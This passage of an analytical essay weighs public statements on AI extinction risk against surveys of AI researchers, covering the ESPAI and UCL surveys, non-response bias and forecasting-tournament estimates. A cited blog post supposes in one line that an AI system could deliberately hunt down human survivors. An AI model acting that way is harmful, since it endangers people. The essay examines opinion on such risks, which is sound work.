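Other writers are less careful. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, claims that there is "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address. As support, it cites the extinction statement, Bengio's personal estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe, and ESPAI's finding that 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

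But 38% is a minority, and neither a list of supporters nor one man's estimate can show what the rest of the field thinks. The 70% who wanted more safety research would have been better evidence, at least for the statements' call to address the threat.

Some advocates also leave out half of the survey question. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that building superintelligence with current methods would go catastrophically wrong. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he described the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The number matches the reported median for 2024, but the question also covered permanent disempowerment.

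Grace concedes in the FAQ that the difference can matter. She writes that it isn't clear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction, and that there is some evidence the share is low, because some respondents wrote in other risks. She adds that shortening the results to "risk of extinction" can mislead. She also accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable, and that such varied answers must be fairly inaccurate on average.

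She does not think any of this affects her main result, that researchers are concerned about extinction or something similarly bad. I agree, as long as the result includes "or something similarly bad". The extinction statement doesn't include that phrase, so the survey supports a somewhat broader worry than the one the signatories endorsed.

The simplest way to test whether AI researchers share the statement's view would be to show them the sentence and ask if they agree. I have not found a survey that did this with published AI researchers, but pollsters have done it with other groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 YouGov poll, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The 70% figure in ESPAI matches the voter poll only by coincidence, because it comes from a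 question about safety research.

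## The view that the statements overstate researchers' concern

A researcher can want more safety research without having extinction in mind. A group of social scientists at University College London (UCL) thinks that most AI researchers worry mainly about things other than extinction. The group surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and published its first results in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). In a later paper on the same survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that "a few powerful voices" dominate the public debate and draw it towards extreme promises and threats.

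Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* quotes the team's description of these people, in which some lead AI companies, some are evangelists for the technology, and some are self-proclaimed "experts". Several signatories of the extinction statement do lead AI companies, but the complaint is as much about people who promise too much as about people who warn of disaster.

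If the typical researcher worries more about fake news or lost jobs than about rogue AI, the extinction statement and the headlines about "experts" have given the public a false impression, even though every signature is genuine.

### What the London team found

The London team invited 99,516 people who had posted papers on arXiv, a website where researchers share their work, usually before peer review, and analysed answers from 4,260 of them. More than three-quarters worked in universities, and 71% had a PhD, according to Tech Brew. Karanam, a member of the team, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they came from more than 90 countries.

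One question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", was open-ended, and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The question doesn't mention extinction, so it avoids some critics' complaint that ESPAI's questions invite alarming answers.

To turn this text into numbers, the team first tried automated methods, but found that reading the answers by hand caught more of the issues people raised. Karanam, who did most of the reading, attached labels such as "bias" or "privacy" to the answers, and the team counted how often each label came up. She acknowledges that the readers' own judgement shaped the categories. These were the most common of about 50 labels, with existential risk added for comparison:

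| Rank | Label | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malicious use (deliberate harm) | 10.6% |
| 2 | Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| 3 | Misinformation | 8.8% |
| 4 | Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| 5 | Public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| 6 | General societal impacts | 5.2% |
| 7 | Hype | 5.1% |
| 8 | Bias | 4.5% |
| 16 | Existential risk | 3.4% |

The 3.4% is about 126 people. The label covered any fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, including harm short of extinction. More researchers worried about people exaggerating what AI can do than about AI causing a catastrophe.

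Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk or alignment was about the same in universities and in industry. Of all respondents, 51% thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks, was inevitable. Even in this group, only 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think so.

The answers were similar when respondents chose from a list. According to Tech Brew, 77% picked misinformation and fake news as a concern, 65% the use of personal data without consent and 59% an increase in cybercrime. Only 9% thought the risks of AI outnumbered the benefits, while 54% thought the reverse. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says the public shares the researchers' concerns about disinformation, data use and cybercrime.

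Karanam calls the results "a clear corrective to the media hype" about existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that governments and researchers should work on the harms that already worry the public instead of speculating about future ones.

### Two other results on the same side

In May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They targeted people with at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of the 6,323 people in that group took part.

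One item was the claim that AI systems' decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. This is probably the strongest single result for the sceptics after the London survey, because it seems to take little concern to call such a catastrophe plausible.

But it is unclear how likely something must be for people to call it plausible. A person who thinks there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe could reasonably answer either way. In that summer's edition of ESPAI, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If the language researchers took "plausible" to mean something like "at least one in ten" or "at least one in five", the two results are fairly close.

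Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a comparison and said they would have agreed with a milder version. Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% are seriously concerned about negative impacts of AI. That seems right for AI harms in general, but it gives the signatories little support, because anyone who found nuclear war too strong would presumably say the same about extinction.

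The sample was also skewed. Michael and colleagues recruited mostly through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. People in the United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of members of the field's main association. Researchers from Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Nobody knows whether this raised or lowered the 36% figure.

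Two other findings from this survey weaken the idea that researchers worry about present harms instead of catastrophe. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents overall to find the catastrophe plausible. Michael and colleagues suggest this could be because AI already disproportionately harms these groups. If so, worry about present harms can increase worry about catastrophe. Also, 58% of respondents agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for language researchers, so at least some supported this priority without finding the catastrophe plausible.

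The survey does support the London team's broader point that public debate can give a false picture of a field. Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in language processing, but 17% actually agreed. If researchers can be wrong by 30 percentage points about their own peers, newspaper readers could easily be wrong about researchers' views on extinction.

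The other result is that 55% of ESPAI respondents attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstanding. Only 11% chose the strongest answer, "almost entirely", and the combined figure was similar in 2022, at 59%. Someone who thinks the signatories speak for the field has to explain why over half of respondents answered this way.

The London survey supports the suggestion by Grace and colleagues that these respondents had the general public in mind. In it, 5.4% of answers named the public's poor understanding of AI as a worry. One person, for example, complained that people fail to recognise that current AI "is not intelligent". Researchers who think the public misunderstands AI would naturally attribute much of the public's concern to that.

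The question also covers every kind of future risk, so a respondent might have been thinking of exaggerated fears about jobs. The answers are weak evidence of what researchers think of Hinton's or Bengio's concern. A colleague could think either of them is wrong about the future but would be unlikely to say he misunderstands AI research.

### Naming one worry and estimating a risk

The London question allows each person one main worry, so it can't show what else they worry about. Most homeowners, if asked for their main worry about their house, would probably mention the roof, the damp or the mortgage. Few would mention fire, but nearly all of them would want fire insurance. People tend to answer an open question with whatever is on their minds, which is more often a problem they already have than an unlikely disaster.

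A researcher might see fake videos every day and also think there is a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. If asked for one worry, she would probably name misinformation. The London team would then count her among the 97% who did not name existential risk, while AI Impacts would count her among the majority who put the chance of such an outcome at 5% or more.

The same thing can happen across a whole group. Suppose that 100 invented researchers answer both ESPAI's AI-advances question and the London question:

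| Number of researchers | Chance each gives to extinction or similar | How many name existential risk as their main worry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1% | 0 |
| 23 | 5% | 0 |
| 30 | 15% | 1 |
| 17 | 60% | 2 |

The median estimate is 5%, the mean is 16%, and 47 of the 100 people give at least 10%, as in the 2023 results for the AI-advances question. But only three name existential risk as their main worry, which is close to the London result. The other 97 might name misuse, jobs, hype or anything else.

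ESPAI provides good evidence that something like this is true of real researchers, because it shows both patterns in a single sample. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information came top, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by the manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh by extreme concern, although more than 30% still thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

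These 1,345 people were a random half of the sample whose median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. The London team's ranking doesn't contradict ESPAI, whose respondents also worry more about misinformation than about rogue AI but still give the worst outcomes a chance most people would find alarming.

Grace also accepts the ranking. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she writes that, anecdotally, AI researchers often seem to be more concerned about issues other than extinction. She disagrees with Karanam about what follows from this. The subtitle of Karanam's article reads "Our survey suggests not", in answer to whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat, but the survey only shows that few of them are *most* concerned about it.

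A sceptic could reply that extinction would be so much worse than misinformation that anyone who believed it had a 5% chance of happening would name it as their main worry. Respondents who don't may have answered 5% only because the survey asked for a number. This suspicion is reasonable, and Grace herself calls the estimates rough. However, people don't usually choose their main worry by multiplying how bad something is by how likely it is. Homeowners who worry more about damp than fire, for example, can still be sincere in wanting fire insurance.

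The reply is more convincing for researchers with high estimates. In the invented group, 17 people think a disaster on the scale of extinction is more likely than not, but only two of them name it as their main worry. The other 15 seem unlikely to name "hype" or "privacy" instead.

In the real survey, about one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or more. If they took their own estimates seriously, most of them would probably name this danger, or a similar one, in a survey like the London one. Whether about 10% of the London respondents did so depends on how the team labelled their answers.

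### How the labels affect the 3%

Karanam writes that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group named the control or alignment of future AI. The team gave those answers a separate label, "alignment and control" (4.0% of answers). It also used separate labels for disempowerment (1.0%), the development of superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%) and unspecified fears about safety (1.6%).

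Some answers under these labels are close to the subject of ESPAI's questions. The sample answer for "disempowerment" describes the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable and general. ESPAI's direct questions cover severe and permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so someone with this worry could well have given a high probability there. The London team did not count the answer as existential risk. The sample answer for "safety" is that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready".

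The five shares add up to 12.0%, but some answers probably appear under more than one label. The shares for all the labels add up to about 137%, so the average answer had between one and two labels, even though the question asked for one thing. The share of answers with at least one of the five labels is therefore between 4.0%, if the labels overlapped completely, and 12.0%, if they did not overlap. Some of these answers may have been about milder problems, such as using today's AI for important decisions without checking it.

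The top of that range would fit the one in ten ESPAI respondents who gave estimates of 25% or more, while the bottom would suggest that many of those respondents worry less about the danger than their estimates indicate. The London team could settle this by publishing how many answers had at least one of the five labels.

The ranking in the table also depends on how finely the team divided the topics. The team split harmful uses of AI into "malicious use", "misuse", "overuse" and "uncritical use", and nearly a quarter of answers had at least one of these labels. Fear of advanced AI is also spread over at least three labels. Merging related labels would move fear of advanced AI up the list, but it would still rank well below harmful uses.

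### Grace's criticism of the London survey

Grace argues in the FAQ that the London survey is larger than ESPAI but worse in most respects that matter. She points out that its response rate was 4%, that its process for choosing whom to invite was not transparent, and that its authors apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. She also found no sign that they tried to reduce or measure non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer think differently from people who don't.

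O'Donovan and colleagues cite the FAQ in their 2026 paper and address some of these points. They report where the names came from (arXiv) and how many people they invited. They give a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed are about 4% of those invited, as Grace says. Her comparison with ESPAI's 15% is slightly unfair, since that figure also includes people who did not finish, but ESPAI's rate is still about twice the 7.6%.

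The team also accepts that the people who chose to answer are unlikely to be perfectly representative. It criticises surveys that ask for the probability of a catastrophe, because they "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that is normal in science. This is a fair criticism of headlines that give only the median, but Grace and colleagues also published the spread of answers.

The exclusions Grace objects to are unlikely to have changed the 3.4% much. If 4,260 people are the 80% that remained, the team left out about 1,065. Even if all of them had answered the open question and named existential risk three times as often as everyone else, the overall share would have been just under 5%.

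Non-response could matter more, because about 96% of the people the team invited did not answer the open question. For the true share to be 10%, they would have to name existential risk about three times as often as those who answered. That seems unlikely, but nobody can rule it out without data on the people who did not answer. Even at 10%, researchers would name existential risk only about as often as misuse, and it would be far from the main worry of most of them.

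The London survey fell between the 2023 and 2024 editions of ESPAI, and the median estimate was at least 5% in both editions, so timing does not explain the difference between the surveys. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the 2024 edition.

But the London survey results are more than two years old. Tech Brew pointed out that they predate reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The share of researchers who would name existential risk today could be quite different.

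## The view that a statement and a survey report different things

Grace and the London team disagree about how worried AI researchers are, but both treat the extinction statement as a claim that a survey could confirm or correct. Other readers think the two can hardly conflict, because the signatories said that a risk deserves worldwide effort, while ESPAI's respondents estimated how likely a similar outcome was. People can agree that a risk deserves effort and still disagree widely about its likelihood. Two neighbours might both buy flood insurance, although one expects a flood within twenty years and the other sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever having one.

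The same ambiguity affects ESPAI's question about how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved. Grace and colleagues point out that a person could find a scenario concerning because it would be especially disastrous, because it was especially likely, or both. Their results don't show which of these reasons respondents had.

### A threshold for signing

To make the argument precise, suppose that people multiply the probability of extinction by the harm it would do, and sign if the result is at least as large as whatever they demand of a global priority:

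probability × harm ≥ threshold

The simplest measure of harm is the number of deaths. The world has about 8.3 billion people, so for someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1%, the expected death toll from extinction is 0.1% of that, or 8.3 million. This is an average over both possibilities, not a prediction, since she thinks it is 99.9% likely that AI will not cause extinction.

The table shows what three people would do at three invented thresholds:

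| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Threshold of 5 million | Threshold of 50 million | Threshold of 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3 million | signs | declines | declines |
| 1% | 83 million | signs | signs | declines |
| 5% | 415 million | signs | signs | signs |

Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 5% thinks it is fifty times as likely as someone who puts it at 0.1% does. If both are willing to sign a statement when the risk exceeds 5 million expected deaths, they will sign the same one.

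People also differ in how many expected deaths they require before they will sign. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% and requires 5 million expected deaths will sign, while someone who puts it at 1% and requires 300 million will not, despite thinking extinction ten times as likely. People differ in whom they count, too. Someone who counts 100 billion future people as well as those alive today gets about 108 million expected deaths from a probability of 0.1%, while someone who counts only the living gets about 80 million from 1%.

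The model leaves out many reasons for not signing a statement. A researcher might think the risk is large but that nobody knows how to reduce it, or dislike the organisers, or never sign anything. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees published in July 2026. On the day it appeared, a podcast released an interview in which he said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. It would have been wrong to read his missing signature as disagreement.

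Still, under this model the survey results fit anything from a large minority of willing signatories to a large majority, because AI Impacts did not ask respondents how likely a risk must be before they consider it a global priority. The 2023 answers to ESPAI's AI-advances question imply that 47% of respondents would sign if everyone required at least a 10% chance. At least half would sign if everyone required 5%, and probably about three-quarters if everyone required 1%, since the lower quartile was most likely 1%. These figures ignore the fact that the question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

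The statement is compatible with a very wide range of survey results, but not with all of them. If the median researcher had put the probability of extinction at one in a million, the expected death toll would be 8,300, and it would be hard to explain why so small a risk belonged on a short list of global priorities.

### Forecasts for all three dangers

The signatories put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. ESPAI has no data for that comparison because it covers only AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about all three dangers in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

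Bridget Williams, who co-wrote the institute's account of the biological results, counts 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) and 80 were experts. The organisers recruited some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk, and Williams says the biorisk experts probably do not represent their field.

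*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) briefly describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Next they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts.

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so the organisers needed another way to reward careful work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

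In the tournament, "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The organisers kept extinction from pathogens out of the debates because they worried that participants might come up with dangerous ideas, and asked about it only in surveys before and after the tournament.

These are the median probabilities of extinction by 2100:

| Group | AI | Nuclear war | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
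| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.01% (engineered only) |
| Experts on the danger in question | 3% | 0.55% | 1.01% (engineered and natural) |

Grace and colleagues quote the AI medians. The nuclear figures and the 0.01% come from readers who cited the full report in comments on the institute's announcement. Williams gives the 1.01%, which comes from only seven biorisk experts. That figure includes natural pathogens, which probably add little, since including them raised the superforecasters' figure only from 0.01% to 0.012%. Two other groups gave estimates for AI, with medians of 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally and 2% among the nuclear and biorisk experts.

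On these numbers, AI is well above the other two dangers rather than alongside them. The superforecasters thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and 38 times as likely as an engineered pathogen. The experts thought it about five times as likely as nuclear war and about three times as likely as an engineered pathogen.

The definition of extinction probably explains much of this. According to the blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war, and even the worst pandemic might miss some isolated communities. But an AI system could deliberately hunt down the survivors.

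However, the signatories called pandemics and nuclear war "societal-scale risks", not extinction risks, and a nuclear war could be a societal-scale disaster without coming close to causing extinction. A fairer comparison would be between extinction from AI and large nuclear or biological disasters. The tournament also covered these, defining a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability by 2100 was 4% for a nuclear catastrophe and 1.8% for a biological one.

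Multiplying these out in the same way as before gives:

- extinction from AI: 0.38% of 8.3 billion, or about 32 million expected deaths
- nuclear catastrophe: 4% of at least 830 million, or at least 33 million
- biological catastrophe: 1.8% of at least 830 million, or at least 15 million

Multiplying medians like this is crude, and the last two figures are minimums. But "alongside" seems a fair word for three numbers of this size. A typical superforecaster could therefore comfortably sign the statement, although 0.38% is less than a tenth of ESPAI's median.

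The table also shows that people can disagree about every probability but agree about a comparison. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', but in both rows AI is about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks, so some people seem to see more danger everywhere, even if they can rank the dangers the same way as people who see less.

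This agreement is limited because the two groups were far apart on how AI compares with pathogens, and because the AI experts' median is uncertain. Grace and colleagues quote a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10%, so the median of similar experts could plausibly be below the nuclear experts' 0.55% for nuclear war.

The tournament's questions about resources support the compatibility view most directly. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different dangers. Both the superforecasters and the experts gave AI the largest share, even though the typical superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI below half a percent. The organisers also asked participants to divide $50 billion in an imagined world where nobody was spending anything on prevention yet. The superforecasters, who answered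 this after the tournament, gave the most to nuclear war and the second most to AI. They probably thought that AI currently receives too little money but doesn't deserve more than nuclear war overall, which is close to what "alongside" means in the statement.

Participants stopped updating these forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups might give higher numbers for AI today. The question format can also change estimates of very small probabilities a great deal.

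*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate did not materially move either the superforecasters or the experts. So far, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on those questions. Their record therefore gives little reason to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%, and a government that wanted them to agree before it set any priorities could wait for decades.

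### Statements and surveys about remedies

The compatibility view works less well for the letters that ask for action, because surveys have asked researchers about action too.

The signatories of the pause letter wanted at least a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems. Seven months later, ESPAI's respondents were divided on whether slower or faster progress would make them more hopeful. Their answers in full were:

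| Preferred rate of progress | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

For this question, respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This should have made slowing down more attractive, because it removed the worry that a careful laboratory or country would fall behind a careless one.

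The answers don't directly show who would have signed the letter. A person could support a six-month halt to the largest training runs and still choose "current speed" for the next five years, if she expected the laboratories to catch up afterwards. Another might prefer slower progress but think a government moratorium would be a disaster. It is much harder to see why someone who wanted faster progress would sign. About four in ten respondents did want faster progress, so here the letter and the survey do seem to show a real disagreement among researchers.

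The 2024 London survey found a similar division, although the wording was different. Tech Brew reports that four in ten respondents opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it.

"Pacing the Frontier" is easier to reconcile with a divided field, because its signatories asked for much less than a pause. In a passage quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, they write that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to do so. Someone happy with the current speed of AI development could also want that option. The Information Age reporter nevertheless wrote that the researchers had "begged" the US government to slow AI development.

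Some signatories wanted a slowdown. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Kim Stachenfeld of Google gave a much milder reason for signing, saying it is important to understand the consequences of technology that companies apply at massive scale.

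The survey closest in time to this letter is a poll of 103 AI researchers that the online news outlet Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Besides the 39.2% who wanted a slowdown, Playtech.ro reports that 15.7% supported a temporary halt and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The percentages fit 102 answers, with 40 for slowing down, 16 for a halt and 26 for the current pace, which would leave 20 people who gave some other answer.

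Fifty-six of the 102 people (55%) wanted a slowdown or a halt. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) presents this majority as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. In ESPAI three years earlier, only 35% wanted slower progress.

The 20-point gap between the surveys doesn't show that opinion moved by 20 points. Even if Cybernews had drawn its respondents at random, the true figure could be from about 45% to 65%. That range is still above ESPAI's 35%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, but differences between the surveys could. Cybernews asked about the most advanced systems, while ESPAI asked about AI progress in general. Cybernews also accepted people who had only contributed to papers, including unreviewed preprints, while AI Impacts invited authors from six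 leading venues. Neither Playtech.ro nor Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll, explains how Cybernews found its respondents or how many people ignored the invitation.

Alliancy notes that the poll's results came after Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic had revived tension over AI safety. Researchers may therefore have been unusually worried that week, or the worried ones may have been more willing to answer. Playtech.ro cautions that the poll doesn't represent a consensus of the whole scientific community.

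The poll seems to support "Pacing the Frontier" more than the pause letter. Anyone who wants a slowdown or a halt presumably wants the tools to achieve it, and some of the 26 people who preferred the current pace might want those tools in reserve. The option closest to the pause letter was a temporary halt, which only about one in six respondents chose, even though alarm was high that month.

The poll also gives some evidence that the policies people favor don't depend closely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. Alliancy reports that more than four in ten respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. If that means fewer than half, then some of the 55% who wanted a slowdown or a halt must have put the chance below 10%. They may have had other dangers in mind. Playtech.ro reports that 37.9% of respondents saw human misuse, such as cyberattacks, as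 the greatest risk of the next ten years, and 20.4% named AI systems with the wrong goals.

### Inferring a probability from a signature

If the compatibility view is right, and someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% can sign the statement, then readers can infer very little from a signature about how likely its signer thinks extinction is.

Under the threshold model, a signature implies only that the probability the signer assigns to extinction is at least the threshold divided by the harm. For someone who would sign only if expected deaths reached 5 million, and who counts only the 8.3 billion people alive today, that minimum is 0.06%. With a threshold of 300 million, it is 3.6%. Outsiders don't know which threshold a signatory used, so they can't tell these cases apart. Yoshua Bengio has publicly estimated a 20% chance of catastrophe, but nobody could have worked that out from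 his signature.

A defender of the statement can argue that a low survey median doesn't contradict the signatories, because they never claimed that extinction was likely. But then she can't use their signatures as evidence that it is likely. The treaty proposal that cites the statement as evidence of a "broad consensus" blurs the distinction between signing the statement and believing that extinction is likely.

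The signatures still show that the signers consider extinction from AI possible and likely enough to take seriously, which refutes the old claim that nobody in the field worries about it.

Signatures would also reveal more if signing required a greater personal sacrifice. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge, in which researchers would promise to halt their work on more capable AI if a set condition were met. It argues that a public willingness to make a personal sacrifice is a stronger statement than an opinion that research should slow down. In the model, the sacrifice raises the threshold for signing, so the people who still sign must on the whole see a higher probability or a greater harm. But an outsider could not tell which, and would still have no number to compare with a survey.

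The organisers of a statement could get that number by asking each signatory for a probability. Many of those who added comments to "Pacing the Frontier" would probably have been willing to give one.

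## Whose opinion is counted

Even if the organisers had asked every signatory for a probability, they would have heard only from people who agreed with the text. The number of names also doesn't show how many researchers disagree. Suppose 400 of the people who signed the extinction statement were also on AI Impacts' 2023 list of about 21,800 authors. They would make up just under 2% of the list, but the other 98% wouldn't necessarily disagree with the statement, because the Center for AI Safety was looking for prominent people and probably never asked most of them.

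ESPAI does survey a known group, but in 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts could reach replied, and roughly 16,000 did not. The missing replies don't matter if those researchers think much as the respondents do, but if they are much less worried, the signatories have less support in the field than Grace believes.

### How different the silent 85% would have to be

On ESPAI's general question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median for everyone AI Impacts reached would be below 5% only if fewer than half of them would give that much. If x is the share of non-respondents who would have done so, that means:

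0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × x < 50%

The solution is x < 48.6%. The median of 5% therefore survives if at least 49% of the silent researchers would have given 5% or more, which is nine percentage points fewer than among those who replied. The table shows the result for other values of x:

| Non-respondents who would give 5% or more | Everyone who would give 5% or more | Median for everyone |
|---|---|---|
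| 58% | 58% | 5% or more |
| 49% | 50% | about 5% |
| 40% | 43% | below 5% |
| 29% | 33% | below 5% |
| 0% | 9% | below 5% |

A gap of nine points is modest, so a critic can reasonably doubt the exact median, but it is much harder to argue that concern is rare. Even in the fourth row, where nonrespondents are half as likely as respondents to give 5% or more, a third of the field does so.

If x were only slightly under 49%, the median would fall to one of the highest answers below 5%, probably about 3%. Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers to the direct question in December 2024 were 1% or lower, and about 10% of those invited replied that year. But for the median of the whole group to be 1%, about 53% of the researchers who didn't reply would have had to answer 1% or lower, roughly twice the share among respondents.

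The 2024 median of 10% is more sensitive to who responded. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median on the AI-advances question rose from 5% to 10% and the mean reached 18.3%. The report's 1,489 answers cover all three direct questions together, and 51% of them were 10% or higher. Since the response rate was 10%, the median for everyone invited would fall below 10% if the researchers who didn't respond were just one or two percentage points less likely to give an answer that high.

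A change in who replied probably doesn't explain the whole doubling of the median. The response rate fell by a third between the two editions, and less worried people may have been the ones who stopped replying. But in that case concern should have risen on other questions too, and it mostly didn't. The share with substantial or extreme concern about false information went from 86% to 83%, and the share wanting slower progress from 35% to 34%. Support for "much slower" progress did rise, from 5% to 9%.

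### What AI Impacts knows about the people who stayed away

A response rate of 15% is ordinary, but that only means that other surveys may also have unrepresentative respondents. In AI Impacts' methods FAQ, Grace cites a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

Grace has better evidence about the people who opened the survey. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Researchers who found the extinction questions silly evidently did not quit in large numbers when they reached them. Grace also considers the worst case, in which the 5% who left early and the 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of all. The corrected medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th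 and 45th percentiles, which are both still 5%.

People who never started are harder to learn about. Most of them could not have known that the survey covered extinction, because the invitation was vague and the word first appeared on the third page of questions, though some might have recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and got response rates of 8% to 9% with each combination of logos before reminders. She warns that this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the emails at the same time.

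Grace also looked separately at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median on the direct questions was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Few of them can have taken the 15-minute survey because they feared extinction, so the overall median of 5% doesn't depend on people with a strong interest in the subject.

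A rough calculation with the general question supports her. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought about the subject "a great deal", a group that should include nearly all the professional AI safety researchers. Even if everyone in that group gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5% and the whole group were removed, 53% of the remaining respondents (47.7 of 89.7 percentage points) would have given at least 5%, so the median would still be 5%.

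But both checks remove worried people from the sample, and neither can add dismissive people who never responded. A researcher may have thought a great deal about extinction risk, concluded that talk of it distracts from real problems, and deleted the survey email for that reason. He would be missing from every subgroup that Grace could examine.

In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part in its survey a link for explaining why, and 12 used it. Two of them wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or more attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". From these few answers, Grace infers that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she thinks even that share is unlikely.

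Suppose that all of these objectors would answer below 5% and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. If objectors make up 10% of non-respondents, 53% of the whole field would give at least 5%, so the median would still be at least 5%. The median falls below 5% once objectors exceed about 16% of non-respondents. Two out of 12 is 17%, but a sample of 12 is too small to distinguish 10% from 17%, or even from 40%.

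The effects could also add up. If the respondents' 58% is too high because safety researchers are over-represented, and the right figure for non-objectors is 53%, then the median would fall just below 5% if objectors made up 10% of researchers.

Differences between demographic groups matter less. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part in 2023 and gave lower probabilities to extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as average to reply and gave higher risk estimates, so their underrepresentation lowers the overall estimate.

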